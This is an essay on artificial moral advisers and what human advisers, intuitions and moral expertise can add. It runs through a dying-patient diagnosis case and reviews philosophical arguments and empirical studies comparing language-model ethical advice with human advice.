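# What human moral judgement can add to advice given alongside advanced AI

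## What a moral adviser does, and when a human contribution is distinctive

A moral adviser helps another person decide what is right and leaves the decision with them. Priests, doctors, hospital ethicists, grandparents and friends have long done this. People now also take moral questions to AI systems, mainly chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing). Readers in some experiments have rated the advice about as highly as an expert's. An AI system in this role is called an artificial moral adviser. Where one is available, a human adviser makes a distinctive contribution by adding something that system would not have supplied.

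Suppose a man is dying and does not know his diagnosis. His relatives know it and want to keep it from him, but they are uneasy enough to ask an adviser whether to tell him. A nurse who hears the plan and finds it wrong before she can say why has a moral intuition, a judgement that seems true to a person who has not inferred it from other judgements. The relatives' silence also has a social meaning, which is what an act expresses to the people involved given their shared practices. Silence about death is tender in some families and insulting in others. An aunt who once spent months pretending to her own dying husband has lived experience, the knowledge a person has from having gone through a situation. A stranger might give the right answer but lack standing, which is what entitles a person to give certain advice apart from the advice being correct. The family can fairly reply that it is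 none of his business.

### Advising, deciding and supervising

The person who decides settles what happens and is responsible for it. The person who supervises an AI system watches what it does and has the authority to correct or stop it. An adviser has neither power. Suppose the hospital uses an AI system to send patients their test results. The clinician who approves each message is supervising. The relatives who choose whether to talk at the bedside or say nothing are deciding, and the chaplain who talks it through with them is advising. One person can hold several of these roles, as the father's doctor probably does. But a human veto over an AI system is a form of control, and it can be justified even if the person holding it sees nothing morally that the system misses.

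*Artificial moral experts* (Rodríguez-López and Rueda, 2023) counts as moral advice both "you should do X" and pointing out what to take into account when someone is hesitating between options. People who ask for a verdict still have to make the decision themselves. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between going to war and staying with the mother who lives only for him. If he consults a priest, he already knows roughly what advice to expect, so in choosing the priest he has partly chosen the answer, and he must still decide whether to follow it. A family makes a similar choice when it asks the oncologist and not the grandmother, or when it asks a chatbot.

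### Three roles for a human adviser

The most familiar role is adviser to the user. The relatives describe their situation to a chatbot in the evening and talk to the chaplain in the morning. The chaplain's contribution depends on what the relatives have already heard, so good advice that only repeats the chatbot's may be welcome but isn't distinctive.

A human can also advise the developers who shape how an AI system answers moral questions. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, imagined an early form of this role, in which a pool of moral experts would set the system's basic constraints. A Catholic or utilitarian expert, for example, could then add more specific principles for users who wanted them. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, suggest that the same pool could help design a procedure for certifying artificial moral advisers. An adviser in this position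 never meets the dying father, but she influences the answers given to every family that asks, so her mistakes can harm many more people.

In the remaining role, the human advises the AI system at its request. Giubilini and Savulescu's software would ask its user what seems morally appropriate in various circumstances and work out a set of rules from the answers. This is a modest version, since the software asks only to learn what this user values. A more ambitious system would ask for a human's judgement as evidence about what is right, and might then change its own view of whether to tell the father.

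### The artificial moral adviser and the ideal observer

Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal predates today's chatbots, but a later paper, *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, treats it as foundational and sets out a design made of several language models. The proposal starts from everyday moral failures. People often lack the information their own principles call for, or the time to use it. Someone who cares about the environment, for example, may be about to throw away a cup without knowing what it is made of or where the rubbish goes. Even when people have the information, bias distorts their judgements, and weakness of will or low blood sugar can stop them acting on a good one.

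The software would take in information about the situation, work out which option best meets moral criteria the user has supplied, and recommend it, perhaps with the other options ranked below. Built-in filters would keep it from recommending killing or stealing. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that this makes it unreliable in the rare cases where such an act is justified. They also expect some of its advice to be unwelcome, and count that as a benefit. A user who says he is a utilitarian (someone who holds that the right act is the one that does the most good overall) might learn that he should give away half his income. He could then give a third, revise his principles, or conclude that utilitarianism was never his view. Philosophers call the goal of such adjustment reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and judgements about cases fit together.

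The model for this adviser is the ideal observer, a figure that the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952. In Firth's theory, calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. The observer knows every non-ethical fact and can imagine and use all of them at once. It is consistent, has no emotions and no particular interests, and is otherwise a normal human being. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* quotes Firth as writing that "any plausible description of an ideal observer will be a partial description of God."

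Giubilini and Savulescu keep the consistency and the absence of emotion, and also the absence of particular interests unless the user instructs otherwise. They give up omniscience because working software has to select the relevant facts. Deciding what counts as relevant is already a moral matter, so they leave that choice to the user. Every piece of advice therefore takes the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Relatives who rank honesty above comfort could get a different answer about the diagnosis from relatives who rank comfort above honesty. Giubilini and Savulescu also allow people to share the software, so that it can weigh a partner's values too. In the diagnosis case, however, the father's values matter most, and nobody can ask him about them outright without risking the secret.

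The adviser probably inherits little authority from the ideal observer. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, stresses that such theories explain what makes acts right, not how to deliberate. A person can find out what an ideal observer would approve of by ordinary means, such as learning the facts or talking to a perceptive friend. A program that has the observer's calm and consistency but lacks its knowledge may consistently make the same mistakes.

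According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002, revised September 2026), critics of the calm ideal observer find it implausible to trust the moral judgement of someone with no emotional responses or interests at all. A defender can add compassion and practical wisdom to the definition, but at some point "ideal" just means that the observer always gets the answer right, which makes the theory circular. Ben-Moshe returns instead to Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined judge whom people construct from their experience of judging one another and then correct for ignorance and self-interest. On that view, the moral standard is built from human reactions, so an adviser that filtered them all out as bias would discard something it needed.

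### The objection from moral psychology

Liu and colleagues argue that the proposal wrongly assumes that a user has one fairly stable set of values to enter. The research they review suggests that people rebuild their moral preferences to suit each situation, influenced by framing, experience and the available options. If so, a user could never record her true values free of bias. Her values can also change later. Liu and colleagues give the example of someone who watches the video of George Floyd's murder, after which an adviser with last month's settings would be relying on values that no longer quite match hers. They regard much of this variability as useful, because people have to respond to situations that no list of principles covers.

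This criticism seems right about a system that stores a declaration of values and applies it. It is less fair to the whole proposal, in which the software also prompts the user with questions on particular occasions and stores revised criteria. It also has less force against a chatbot that starts from whatever the relatives say that evening. Liu and colleagues set aside artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), but they suggest that a system able to track every shift in a user's priorities might count as one.

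Their worry about how people respond to advice applies more widely. Accepting or rejecting advice is also a moral judgement, open to the same biases that the adviser should correct. People tend to accept advice that suits them, and a system that learns from what they accept could gradually start to produce advice that matches their existing views. Relatives who have already decided to say nothing may keep rephrasing the question until the chatbot's answer supports that decision. They can do the same with human advisers, by going from the chaplain to an uncle who is more likely to agree.

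Liu and colleagues also note that the software gives users no motive to follow its advice. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) want designers to address this by building advisers that inspire people to act morally instead of merely telling them how. Liu and colleagues add that, unlike a human mentor, an adviser without a body has no moral experience of its own to share.

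They are more hopeful about a narrow system for clinicians, who already work with four agreed principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. But these principles don't settle the diagnosis case. Respect for autonomy is a reason to tell the father, the relatives will say that telling him does harm, and someone still has to weigh autonomy against harm. IBM's Watson, a medical system that Giubilini and Savulescu had offered as a precedent, recommended cancer treatments based only on disease-free survival. Liu and colleagues report that it could not take account of what patients valued, and that IBM shelved the project in 2020.

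### Whether moral experts exist

One objection to the idea of human moral advisers is that nobody is an expert in morality. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that moral philosophers can be experts because they know the theories and concepts, have practice in argument, and have time to think. Rodríguez-López and Rueda defend the existence of moral experts against four objections.

One objection is that expertise needs objective truths and ethics has none. Rodríguez-López and Rueda answer that this assumes what it should prove, and that critics of film or literature can be better or worse without such truths. Another objection is that philosophers disagree. They reply that different theories often reach the same conclusion, that many disputes are really about facts, and that ethics is no more divided than other fields. The last claim is hard to accept as it stands, because two ethicists could agree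 on every fact about the dying father, including how he would take the news, and still disagree about telling him. Rodríguez-López and Rueda's practical suggestion to consult more than one expert still holds.

Another objection is that all competent adults are moral experts, so in effect none are. The reply is that everyone has to make moral judgements, but some people make them better. A final objection, from autonomy, is that people should live by their own judgements. Rodríguez-López and Rueda answer that a person can choose an adviser, ask for reasons and weigh them without surrendering her judgement, much as a patient does with a doctor. Whether she may ever follow moral advice without understanding the reasons is a separate dispute, about deference.

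Much of the disagreement fades once we separate the different meanings of "expert". The philosopher Julia Driver distinguishes people who reach true moral judgements more often than others, people who act well more often, and people with unusual insight into the nature of morality. Singer's philosophers have their best claim to the third kind of expertise. The aunt who nursed her husband may lack that insight and still be the better person to ask about the father. Rodríguez-López and Rueda think an AI system could also qualify as an expert. Their candidate is a proposed "Socratic" assistant that questions users and tests their reasoning. They leave open whether it would understand anything, because they think what matters for advice is whether it helps the user understand.

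### Three tests of a distinctive contribution

To judge whether a human adds anything to a particular system, it is more useful to ask what the user would have lacked without her than to ask whether she is a moral expert, which doesn't settle the matter.

A human passes the **information test** if she knows something relevant that the system does not. Kawall quotes the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker, who observes that close friends, parents, teachers and counsellors have special opportunities to learn what a situation is like for the people in it. The father's sister may remember that he never forgave the family for hiding his own mother's illness. Once somebody types that into the chatbot, she no longer has an advantage on this point, although she had to recognise that it was worth mentioning.

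A human can pass the **different-errors test** while knowing no more than the system and judging worse overall. Kawall also quotes the philosopher Marilyn Friedman on why people need others to find their biases, since a prejudice its owner cannot see may be obvious to someone else. The same reasoning applies to a pair of advisers. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions with right answers, the AI system is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the human is wrong 30 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are then wrong in 6 per cent of cases and both right in 56 per cent. When they agree, they are right about 90 per cent of the time (56 out of 62), against 80 per cent for the system alone.

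When the human and the system disagree, which happens in 38 per cent of cases, the family knows that one of them is wrong but not which. If it follows the system every time, it is right 80 per cent of the time overall, the same as if it had never asked the human. It does better only if the disagreement leads someone to look again and find the mistake. Researchers use the term complementarity when the two together do better than the better of them alone. It is also generous to assume that their errors are independent, because language models learn from human writing and may well pick up the blind spots of the people they advise.

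A human passes the **role test** if she can do something in the exchange that the system cannot, however good its answers are. She might sit with the father while he takes in the news, or answer to the family next year for her advice. Holding his hand is good, but it counts here only if it bears on the advice, for instance because the family can reasonably accept "tell him" only from someone who will be there when he hears the news.

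### Gaps in present systems and gaps in any system

A human may pass one of these tests today only because current systems are poor, or for a reason that no improvement in them would change. Giubilini and Savulescu concede a gap of each kind. They wrote in 2017 that human skills were still better in very complex situations than any software then available. Anyone repeating that claim now has to test it on current systems. They also concede that if accepting a moral claim involves an emotional attitude of approval, the software cannot supply that attitude for the user. Better engineering would not remove this limit. But the limit doesn't by itself give a human adviser a distinctive role, because the relatives have to do the approving themselves, and the chaplain can't do it for them either.

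Firth's observer is a useful limiting case. An adviser that knew every non-ethical fact would leave a human nothing to add on the information test. If it also reasoned without error, a human would have nothing to add on the different-errors test either, unless the critics are right that a lack of emotions itself makes a judge get moral questions wrong. Real systems are nowhere near omniscient, and some facts may stay out of their reach for a long time, such as what the father would say only to his brother, but a system could in principle acquire them. The role test looks like the most promising source of a lasting human contribution, though some of the difference between humans and AI systems there may be a matter of custom. A hospital could let an AI system break bad news to patients next year, and families might get used to it.

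## Moral competence, and how AI advice compares with human advice

How much the chaplain can add to the chatbot's advice depends on how good that advice already is, which can mean either moral performance or moral competence. Moral performance is giving morally acceptable answers, whatever produces them, while moral competence is giving them because of the considerations that make them right. Suppose the chatbot advises the relatives to find out gently how much the father wants to know before they decide anything. That is probably decent advice, so the chatbot has performed well. It has shown competence only if it gave the advice because the father's wishes matter, rather than because such advice usually follows questions like theirs.

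### The facsimile problem

A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities called this the facsimile problem in *Nature* in February 2026. A model's training text includes the standard moral dilemmas and much of the commentary on them, so a fluent answer with sensible reasons may be a copy of someone else's thinking.

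*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) says that an imitator lacks stable underlying commitments. A system without them might favour honesty this evening and comfort tomorrow morning, and the relatives could discover that by asking twice. Imitation is a slightly different problem, though, because an imitator can also be perfectly consistent, in which case asking twice would not expose it.

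The philosopher Joshua May, who worked on the *Nature* paper, described the tests it proposes to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. Researchers should write questions that no model has met before and that a model can't answer well just by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. They should also vary the wording and format of each case, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or called for a short open reply. And they should vary the details of a case, including some that matter and some that don't, because a competent adviser's verdict should change only with the details that matter. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference.

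Values also differ between cultures, and May and his co-authors don't think a clever test can solve that. They suggest different cultures may need separate evaluations. May himself doesn't believe current AI systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

Some people use "moral competence" to mean more than this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models don't have it. Better tests of reasoning could not show that a system met this stronger requirement, because a system could respond to all the right considerations without caring about any of them.

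### Whether human advisers would pass

People can imitate moral reasoning too. A chaplain who tells relatives that patients have a right to know may be repeating a phrase from a training course, and an uncle may be repeating what a priest said at another bedside. Listeners rarely check whether an adviser has reasoned through good advice before crediting them with good judgement.

A fair comparison would give human advisers the same tests, and some would do badly. The research that Liu and colleagues reviewed suggests that framing shifts people's moral preferences, so rewording a question would change many people's answers too. But passing would be stronger evidence of moral competence in a human than in a language model. No chaplain has memorised the whole literature on truth-telling in medicine, so if she sees what matters in a case unlike any she has met, she is probably not reciting. A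 model might give the same answer because its training text included a very similar case. That possibility is a reason to set models harder and stranger questions, but not to assume that the chaplain would pass.

Competence also matters less for judging a single piece of advice than for predicting whether later advice will be as good. The relatives can read the chatbot's reasons and judge them, wherever the reasons came from, but they can't see whether it would do as well next month with a different illness and a more complicated family. May and his co-authors argue that competence is probably the best evidence for reliable performance at scale. A system that only imitates competence should do well on familiar, tidy cases and worse on unfamiliar or cluttered ones, and researchers can test that.

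### Blind comparisons of written advice

Most of the evidence so far concerns performance, and much of it comes from asking readers which answer they prefer. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 68 undergraduates to explain why ten acts were or weren't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers paired the best human answer for each act with the first answer from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and showed the pairs to 286 American adults without mentioning computers. Readers judged GPT-4's answers more intelligent, rational, fair and trustworthy, with no clear difference in compassion. When told that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80 per cent of participants identified it more than half the time. The study tested explanations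 of why acts are or aren't wrong, which is quite a different task from giving someone advice.

Dillion and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to real advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, report that readers in that study rated advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, above advice from a representative sample of people on qualities including trustworthiness and correctness. The model also scored higher than The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas. Meincke and colleagues caution that some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

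Their own experiments avoid it by using twenty dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release in March 2023. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. In a pilot that autumn they recruited 187 people: 100 from an online panel, 69 business students, and 18 experts, who were academics and clergy. Some participants rated the usefulness of one piece of advice at a time, from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written it. They rated GPT-4 and Appiah about equally, with an estimated difference of 0.11 of a point in GPT-4's favour, but the data would fit anything from a disadvantage of a quarter of a point to an advantage of half a point.

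Other participants read both answers and chose the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The online panel chose it most often, at 59.6 per cent, and the business students were almost evenly split, at 51.3 per cent. The experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but this result was not statistically significant. Only eleven experts took part in this half of the pilot, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 75 per cent. The pilot therefore doesn't establish whether trained people prefer GPT-4's advice or Appiah's, though it does show that the experts didn't reject GPT-4's out of hand.

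The main experiment used the same dilemmas with 642 lay people in three groups. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the human 72.6 per cent of the time. Another group read both pieces of advice, labelled by author, and chose Appiah's as more useful 53.2 per cent of the time. The third group read the same advice without labels and chose Appiah's 46.3 per cent of the time.

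Meincke and colleagues warn that the question differed between groups, so the drop from 72.6 to 53.2 per cent may not show people overcoming a prejudice once they see how good the advice is. The group that saw no advice said whom they would rather ask, and the others said which text was more useful. Someone could sensibly prefer to ask a human, for reasons that have more to do with the adviser's standing than with the quality of the advice, and still think the AI wrote the more useful letter. The comparison between labelled and unlabelled advice is cleaner, because both groups answered the same question about the same texts. Labelling lowered the share who preferred the AI's text by about seven percentage points.

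On four of the twenty dilemmas, though, participants who had read GPT-4's advice chose the AI less often than participants who hadn't. These dilemmas were less emotional, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear, and Appiah said plainly what to do while GPT-4 stayed abstract. Four cases picked out afterwards can't prove much, but it is a familiar problem to ask for advice and get only a list of considerations.

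The set-up also removed most of what a human adviser normally brings. Like GPT-4, Appiah had only a single letter to go on. He couldn't ask the writer questions or see how she took the answer, as a chaplain can. The experiments therefore compare GPT-4 with a very good human adviser working under a columnist's constraints. They don't show how GPT-4 would compare with an adviser who has an hour to talk and knows the family.

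*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) examined more closely what readers believe about the author. The paper appeared in August 2026 but tested models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, which came before GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about current systems. Participants read short justifications for decisions in sixty scenarios, guessed whether a human or a computer had written each, and said whether they agreed. They guessed correctly 64 per cent of the time with the older model and 71 per cent with the newer one. In the most wrenching dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed more with the newer model's answers than with the human ones. Yet across the scenarios, they agreed less with justifications they believed a computer had written, even when a person had written them.

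Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. The causation could also run the other way, because a reader who dislikes an argument may conclude that a machine must have produced it. Participants formed their own beliefs about the source, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Meincke and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so their seven points are the better estimate of the effect of knowing the source.

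### Finding what matters in a cluttered case

All these readers judged answers to questions that someone had already stripped of irrelevant detail. A letter to a columnist, for example, usually says what is troubling the writer. The relatives' own account might run to three pages about hospital food and a quarrel over visiting hours, with one line about the father asking his nurse how long people "usually" stay on this ward. To pick out that line, an adviser needs moral sensitivity, which is the ability to notice which features of a situation matter morally before anyone points them out.

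Researchers have mostly skipped this step. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. Almost all used cases that already highlighted the morally relevant features. By their count, only one gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what was morally relevant. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more before judging.

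Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to fill the gap with two experiments. The participants were six models from 2024 and early 2025 and lay people from an online panel. For each short case, or vignette, every participant had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why each mattered, reach a conclusion, and name any further information worth having. Other lay people then read the answers in pairs and judged which was better on each of these five tasks.

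Kilov and colleagues analysed the results with a Bradley–Terry model, which uses the outcomes of pairwise contests to give each contestant a strength score. They set the score for lay answers at zero, so a contestant with score β beats a lay answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−β). A score of +0.33 means winning about 58 per cent of contests against lay answers, and a score of −0.35 means winning about 41 per cent.

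One experiment used twelve vignettes from published research. No model's answers were significantly worse than the lay answers on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o's were significantly better on four. For the other experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared twelve new vignettes from unpublished stories, removed morally loaded language, and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. They also recruited professional philosophers. The table gives win rates against the lay answer for finding the relevant features, and "no clear difference" means not statistically significant.

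| Contestant | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Professional philosophers | did not take part | no clear difference |

On the new vignettes, three of the six models did worse than lay people at finding the morally relevant features, and none did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse at weighing those features. Once they had listed the features, neither the lay people nor any model stood out at giving reasons or drawing conclusions. This is roughly what the facsimile problem would predict, since a model that had copied its moral reasoning could still argue well from the features it had found but would do worse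 at finding them.

The evidence for that reading is weak, however. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest model at this task, won about two contests in five. Each experiment used only twelve vignettes, mostly about relationships between individuals. Unlike the published vignettes, the new ones were unfamiliar and cluttered, lacked moral vocabulary, and were tested with a different set of lay answers and raters. Any of these differences could have changed the scores. GPT-4o also did the rewriting, which might have made the new vignettes easier for it.

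The human answers were not typical either. Kilov and colleagues collected several for each vignette and used the best one, chosen partly for how full and persuasive its justifications were. An average relative or friend would probably have done worse than the "lay person" in these comparisons. Nobody matched the human and machine answers for style, and it is hard to say which side that helped.

The philosophers' result also calls for caution. Lay raters judged them to have done about as well as the lay people on all five tasks. That might mean that training in moral philosophy adds little to the skill of noticing, in which case the relatives would do as well to ask the aunt as a philosopher. Or it might mean that lay raters don't notice when a philosopher has seen something they missed. The raters did not agree very strongly. On average, 72 to 73 per cent of those who judged a given pair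 sided with the majority, and with about nine to twelve raters per pair, random choices would have produced 61 to 64 per cent.

### Expert checklists and the models of 2026

An alternative to asking lay readers is to have experts write down in advance what a good answer should contain. For *MOREBENCH* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025), 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. A little over half of the scenarios ask for advice, and in the rest an AI system has to act on its own. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). A language model then checks which criteria a tested model's reasoning meets.

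The fourteen models, all from 2025, satisfied on average about 81 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful recommendations, but only about 48 per cent of those for explaining how competing considerations bear on one another. Scores for the latter ranged from 27 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65 per cent for one of the Qwen3 models. Chiu and colleagues also noticed that two Claude models often recommended a "nuanced compromise" without any concrete steps, similar to GPT-4's abstract advice about the beach gear. When told to reason within a particular moral theory, the models did better with utilitarianism and Kantian ethics (about 65 per cent each) than with Aristotle's virtue ethics (58 per cent). A user who set up an adviser with virtues as its principles, as Giubilini and Savulescu's software would allow, might therefore get worse advice than a utilitarian would.

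Low scores like these don't show that models reason worse than people. Chiu and colleagues also asked experts to write their best reasoning on thirty of the cases, in about 500 words each, and those essays scored only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1. A list of everything relevant is far longer than any sensible piece of advice. The chaplain, for example, wouldn't read twenty considerations to the relatives.

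*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues on similar grounds that the benchmark understates the models' ability. The experts had written checklists while the models wrote answers, so Zhu and Lazar had the models write checklists too. On a sample of 100 cases, checklists by two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, captured 89 and 88 per cent of the content of the human checklists. The models' ordinary answers to the same cases had scored about 70 per cent. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the human checklists broke the benchmark's own requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting those checklists raised the models' scores by 18 points on average. RIET Lab reports something similar from its own small benchmark of twelve leading models. In follow-up experiments, it traced much of the low scoring to output format and the framing of the task.

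This is good evidence that recent models can list the considerations a philosopher would list, but weaker evidence that they can tell what matters in a particular case. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 whose ordinary answers scored only 54 per cent, captured 86 per cent of the human content, nearly as much as the best models. The task may therefore mainly reward writing a long, sensible list, and such a list can include the father's question to the nurse without marking it as especially important.

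Zhu and Lazar also counted the considerations that appeared only in the human checklists or only in the models' checklists, using 100 cases chosen because the human checklists seemed to hold the most unmatched points. The models had more than twice as many of these considerations as the humans. But Claude Opus 4.6's checklists lacked an average of 1.7 human points per case, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's lacked 2.8. GPT-5.4 helped to decide what counted as missing, and nobody has shown that the missing points were important. Still, a human who adds one or two relevant considerations to a long machine-made list would pass the information test, at least until someone gives the model those considerations.

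In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) returned to cluttered cases with eight current models and were more hopeful than after the contests with lay people. They generated 1,000 vignettes and asked each model to list the morally relevant features, first from the plain text and then with distractions added: an emotional story before the case, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated chat history. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the meaning of the lists stayed much the same.

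A stable list can still be wrong, because an adviser who never notices the father's question will miss it with or without the paragraph about hospital food. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier studies to establish that models do well on the plain cases. They also favoured vignettes whose vocabulary most clearly marked their moral theme, whereas the earlier contests had removed such vocabulary. This made the test easier, since irrelevant detail is less likely to obscure an obvious theme than a subtle one. They measured similarity with software that compares the meaning of texts. Zhu and Lazar, who also used such software, caution that it is not specifically sensitive to moral differences.

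A model may also notice the same features each time and still reach different verdicts. Zhu and Lazar cite an experiment by Shaw and colleagues (2026) in which emotional stories of the same kind shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. A chatbot could list the father's wishes every time but give them less weight after the relatives describe a terrible week.

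### What readers' ratings show about correctness

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an opinion piece, calls current systems "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". This is believable if it refers to written performance on ordinary questions. The 2024 and 2025 models already matched or beat hand-picked lay answers on the published vignettes, and readers found GPT-4's advice about as useful as a professional's. It is harder to say whether the advice was right, because none of these comparisons had an answer key.

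Kilov and colleagues use arithmetic to explain the difficulty. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. People who shared that belief would rate the system highly. In arithmetic someone can prove them wrong, but there is no agreed proof that the father should be told. Three-quarters of the papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey scored models against a reference answer, often one drawn from crowdsourced judgements, so a model that repeated the crowd's errors would have been marked correct.

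Writing quality also affects the ratings. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the advice and its delivery together, so good writing may have made up for weak reasoning. Pleasing people and reasoning well may also be separate skills. Chiu and colleagues found almost no correlation between models' scores on the study's criteria and their rankings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. The study covered fourteen models, so this is only suggestive, and the criteria have problems too.

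Meincke and colleagues told the participants who rated the advice to imagine being the person who had written to the column. That is reasonable for measuring how useful advice is to the person who asks for it, but moral advice also affects people who didn't ask. If the relatives wrote in about the diagnosis, readers would rate the reply from the relatives' side and not the father's, though he has the most at stake. Advice that made silence feel loving and sensible might then do very well.

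High ratings are decent evidence that a system avoids gross mistakes in ordinary cases. Clergy and academics who work on ethics read GPT-4's advice and did not find it clearly worse than Appiah's, and they would presumably have noticed if it had been cruel or had ignored an obvious victim. But ratings are poor evidence that a system gets disputed cases right. This is also true of human advisers, since a chaplain whom every family loves may be telling families what they want to hear.

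Snoswell and colleagues propose that researchers assess whether a verdict is reasonable and the reasoning consistent, rather than whether the verdict matches a reference answer. Only ten of the 69 papers had assessed reasonableness. Their proposal suits the diagnosis case, where thoughtful people disagree about what to do. But somebody has to decide which verdicts are reasonable, and when the theories conflict, that person will probably have to rely on her intuition about the case.

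## Moral intuition as evidence

Relying on an intuition about the father's case is sensible if the way a case strikes a person is evidence about what is right. A human adviser might then have evidence that a chatbot lacks.

### What an intuition is

The nurse had a moral intuition about the relatives' plan, meaning that it seemed wrong to her and she had not inferred this from anything else. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes moral intuition as tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words or turn into rules that everyone would accept. But an intuition can be false, so "knowledge" is too strong a word.

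Her stomach may have tightened as well. That gut feeling becomes a judgement only when she takes it as a sign that the plan is wrong. She might have felt the same because the corridor reminded her of another death. Or she might have applied a rule from her training, that patients have a right to know, so quickly that she didn't notice. Her verdict would then be a fast inference, only as reliable as the rule.

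Prejudice is harder to separate from intuition, because the two can feel exactly the same. Suppose the nurse would have found the same secret natural in a family that spoke with her own accent. Then she was reacting to the accent, and she probably won't discover this by introspection. She, or someone who knows her, has to imagine the case again with only the accent changed. May and his co-authors want researchers to test language models in much the same way.

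### Reflective equilibrium and the trolley cases

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of how to use intuitions without trusting them blindly. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he starts from considered judgements, which a person makes confidently, while calm and informed, and with nothing to gain from either answer. She then looks for principles that would lead to those judgements. If a principle and a judgement conflict, she can revise either, and she continues until they fit. That fit is the reflective equilibrium that Giubilini and Savulescu hoped their software would encourage. In a wider version, she also considers rival moral theories and the arguments for them.

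The standard illustration is a pair of cases by Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can pull a lever to divert it onto a siding, where it will kill one. Most people think you may pull the lever. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people think you may not push him, although this would also kill one person to save five.

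"Save as many as you can" fits the lever case but not the bridge case. A better principle might be that you may not use someone's body as a means of saving others. This allows pulling the lever, because the five would be just as safe if the siding were empty, but forbids pushing the man off the bridge, because his body is what stops the trolley. Thomson then imagined a siding that loops back towards the five, so that the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the siding. Many people still think you may pull the lever, which counts against this principle. In 2008 Thomson decided that a bystander may not turn the trolley even in the simple case, letting a principle overrule an intuition that most of her readers shared. Intuitions count as evidence in this method, but enough other evidence can outweigh them.

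### The argument for asking humans

If intuitions work like this, there is a simple argument that AI systems will go on needing human advice:

1. Moral intuitions are evidence about what is right.
2. An AI system has no moral intuitions, and has at best a model of human ones.
3. Such a model can fail in cases unlike those it learned from.
4. So in new cases we need human intuitions, and the model can't replace them.

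The conclusion needs more support. A model's failure in new cases is a reason to ask humans only if humans do better, or at least make different mistakes. But people also formed their intuitions on old cases. Suppose a company offers to let the dying father talk with a convincing imitation of his late wife's voice. The chaplain may feel strongly that this is wrong. Her discomfort could be insight, or it could be the usual reaction to something unfamiliar.

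### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument is an attempt to discredit a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. If a man distrusts his neighbour only because the neighbour looks like a villain in an old film, he should stop once he realises this.

Peter Singer argued in 2005 that the footbridge intuition has a similar history. For most of human evolution, people could hurt one another only at close range, by hitting or pushing, and our ancestors evolved a strong aversion to that. They did not evolve an aversion to harming someone by pulling a lever, because they had no way to do so. Singer thinks this difference has no moral importance. He would drop the intuition against pushing and keep the judgement that five deaths are worse than one.

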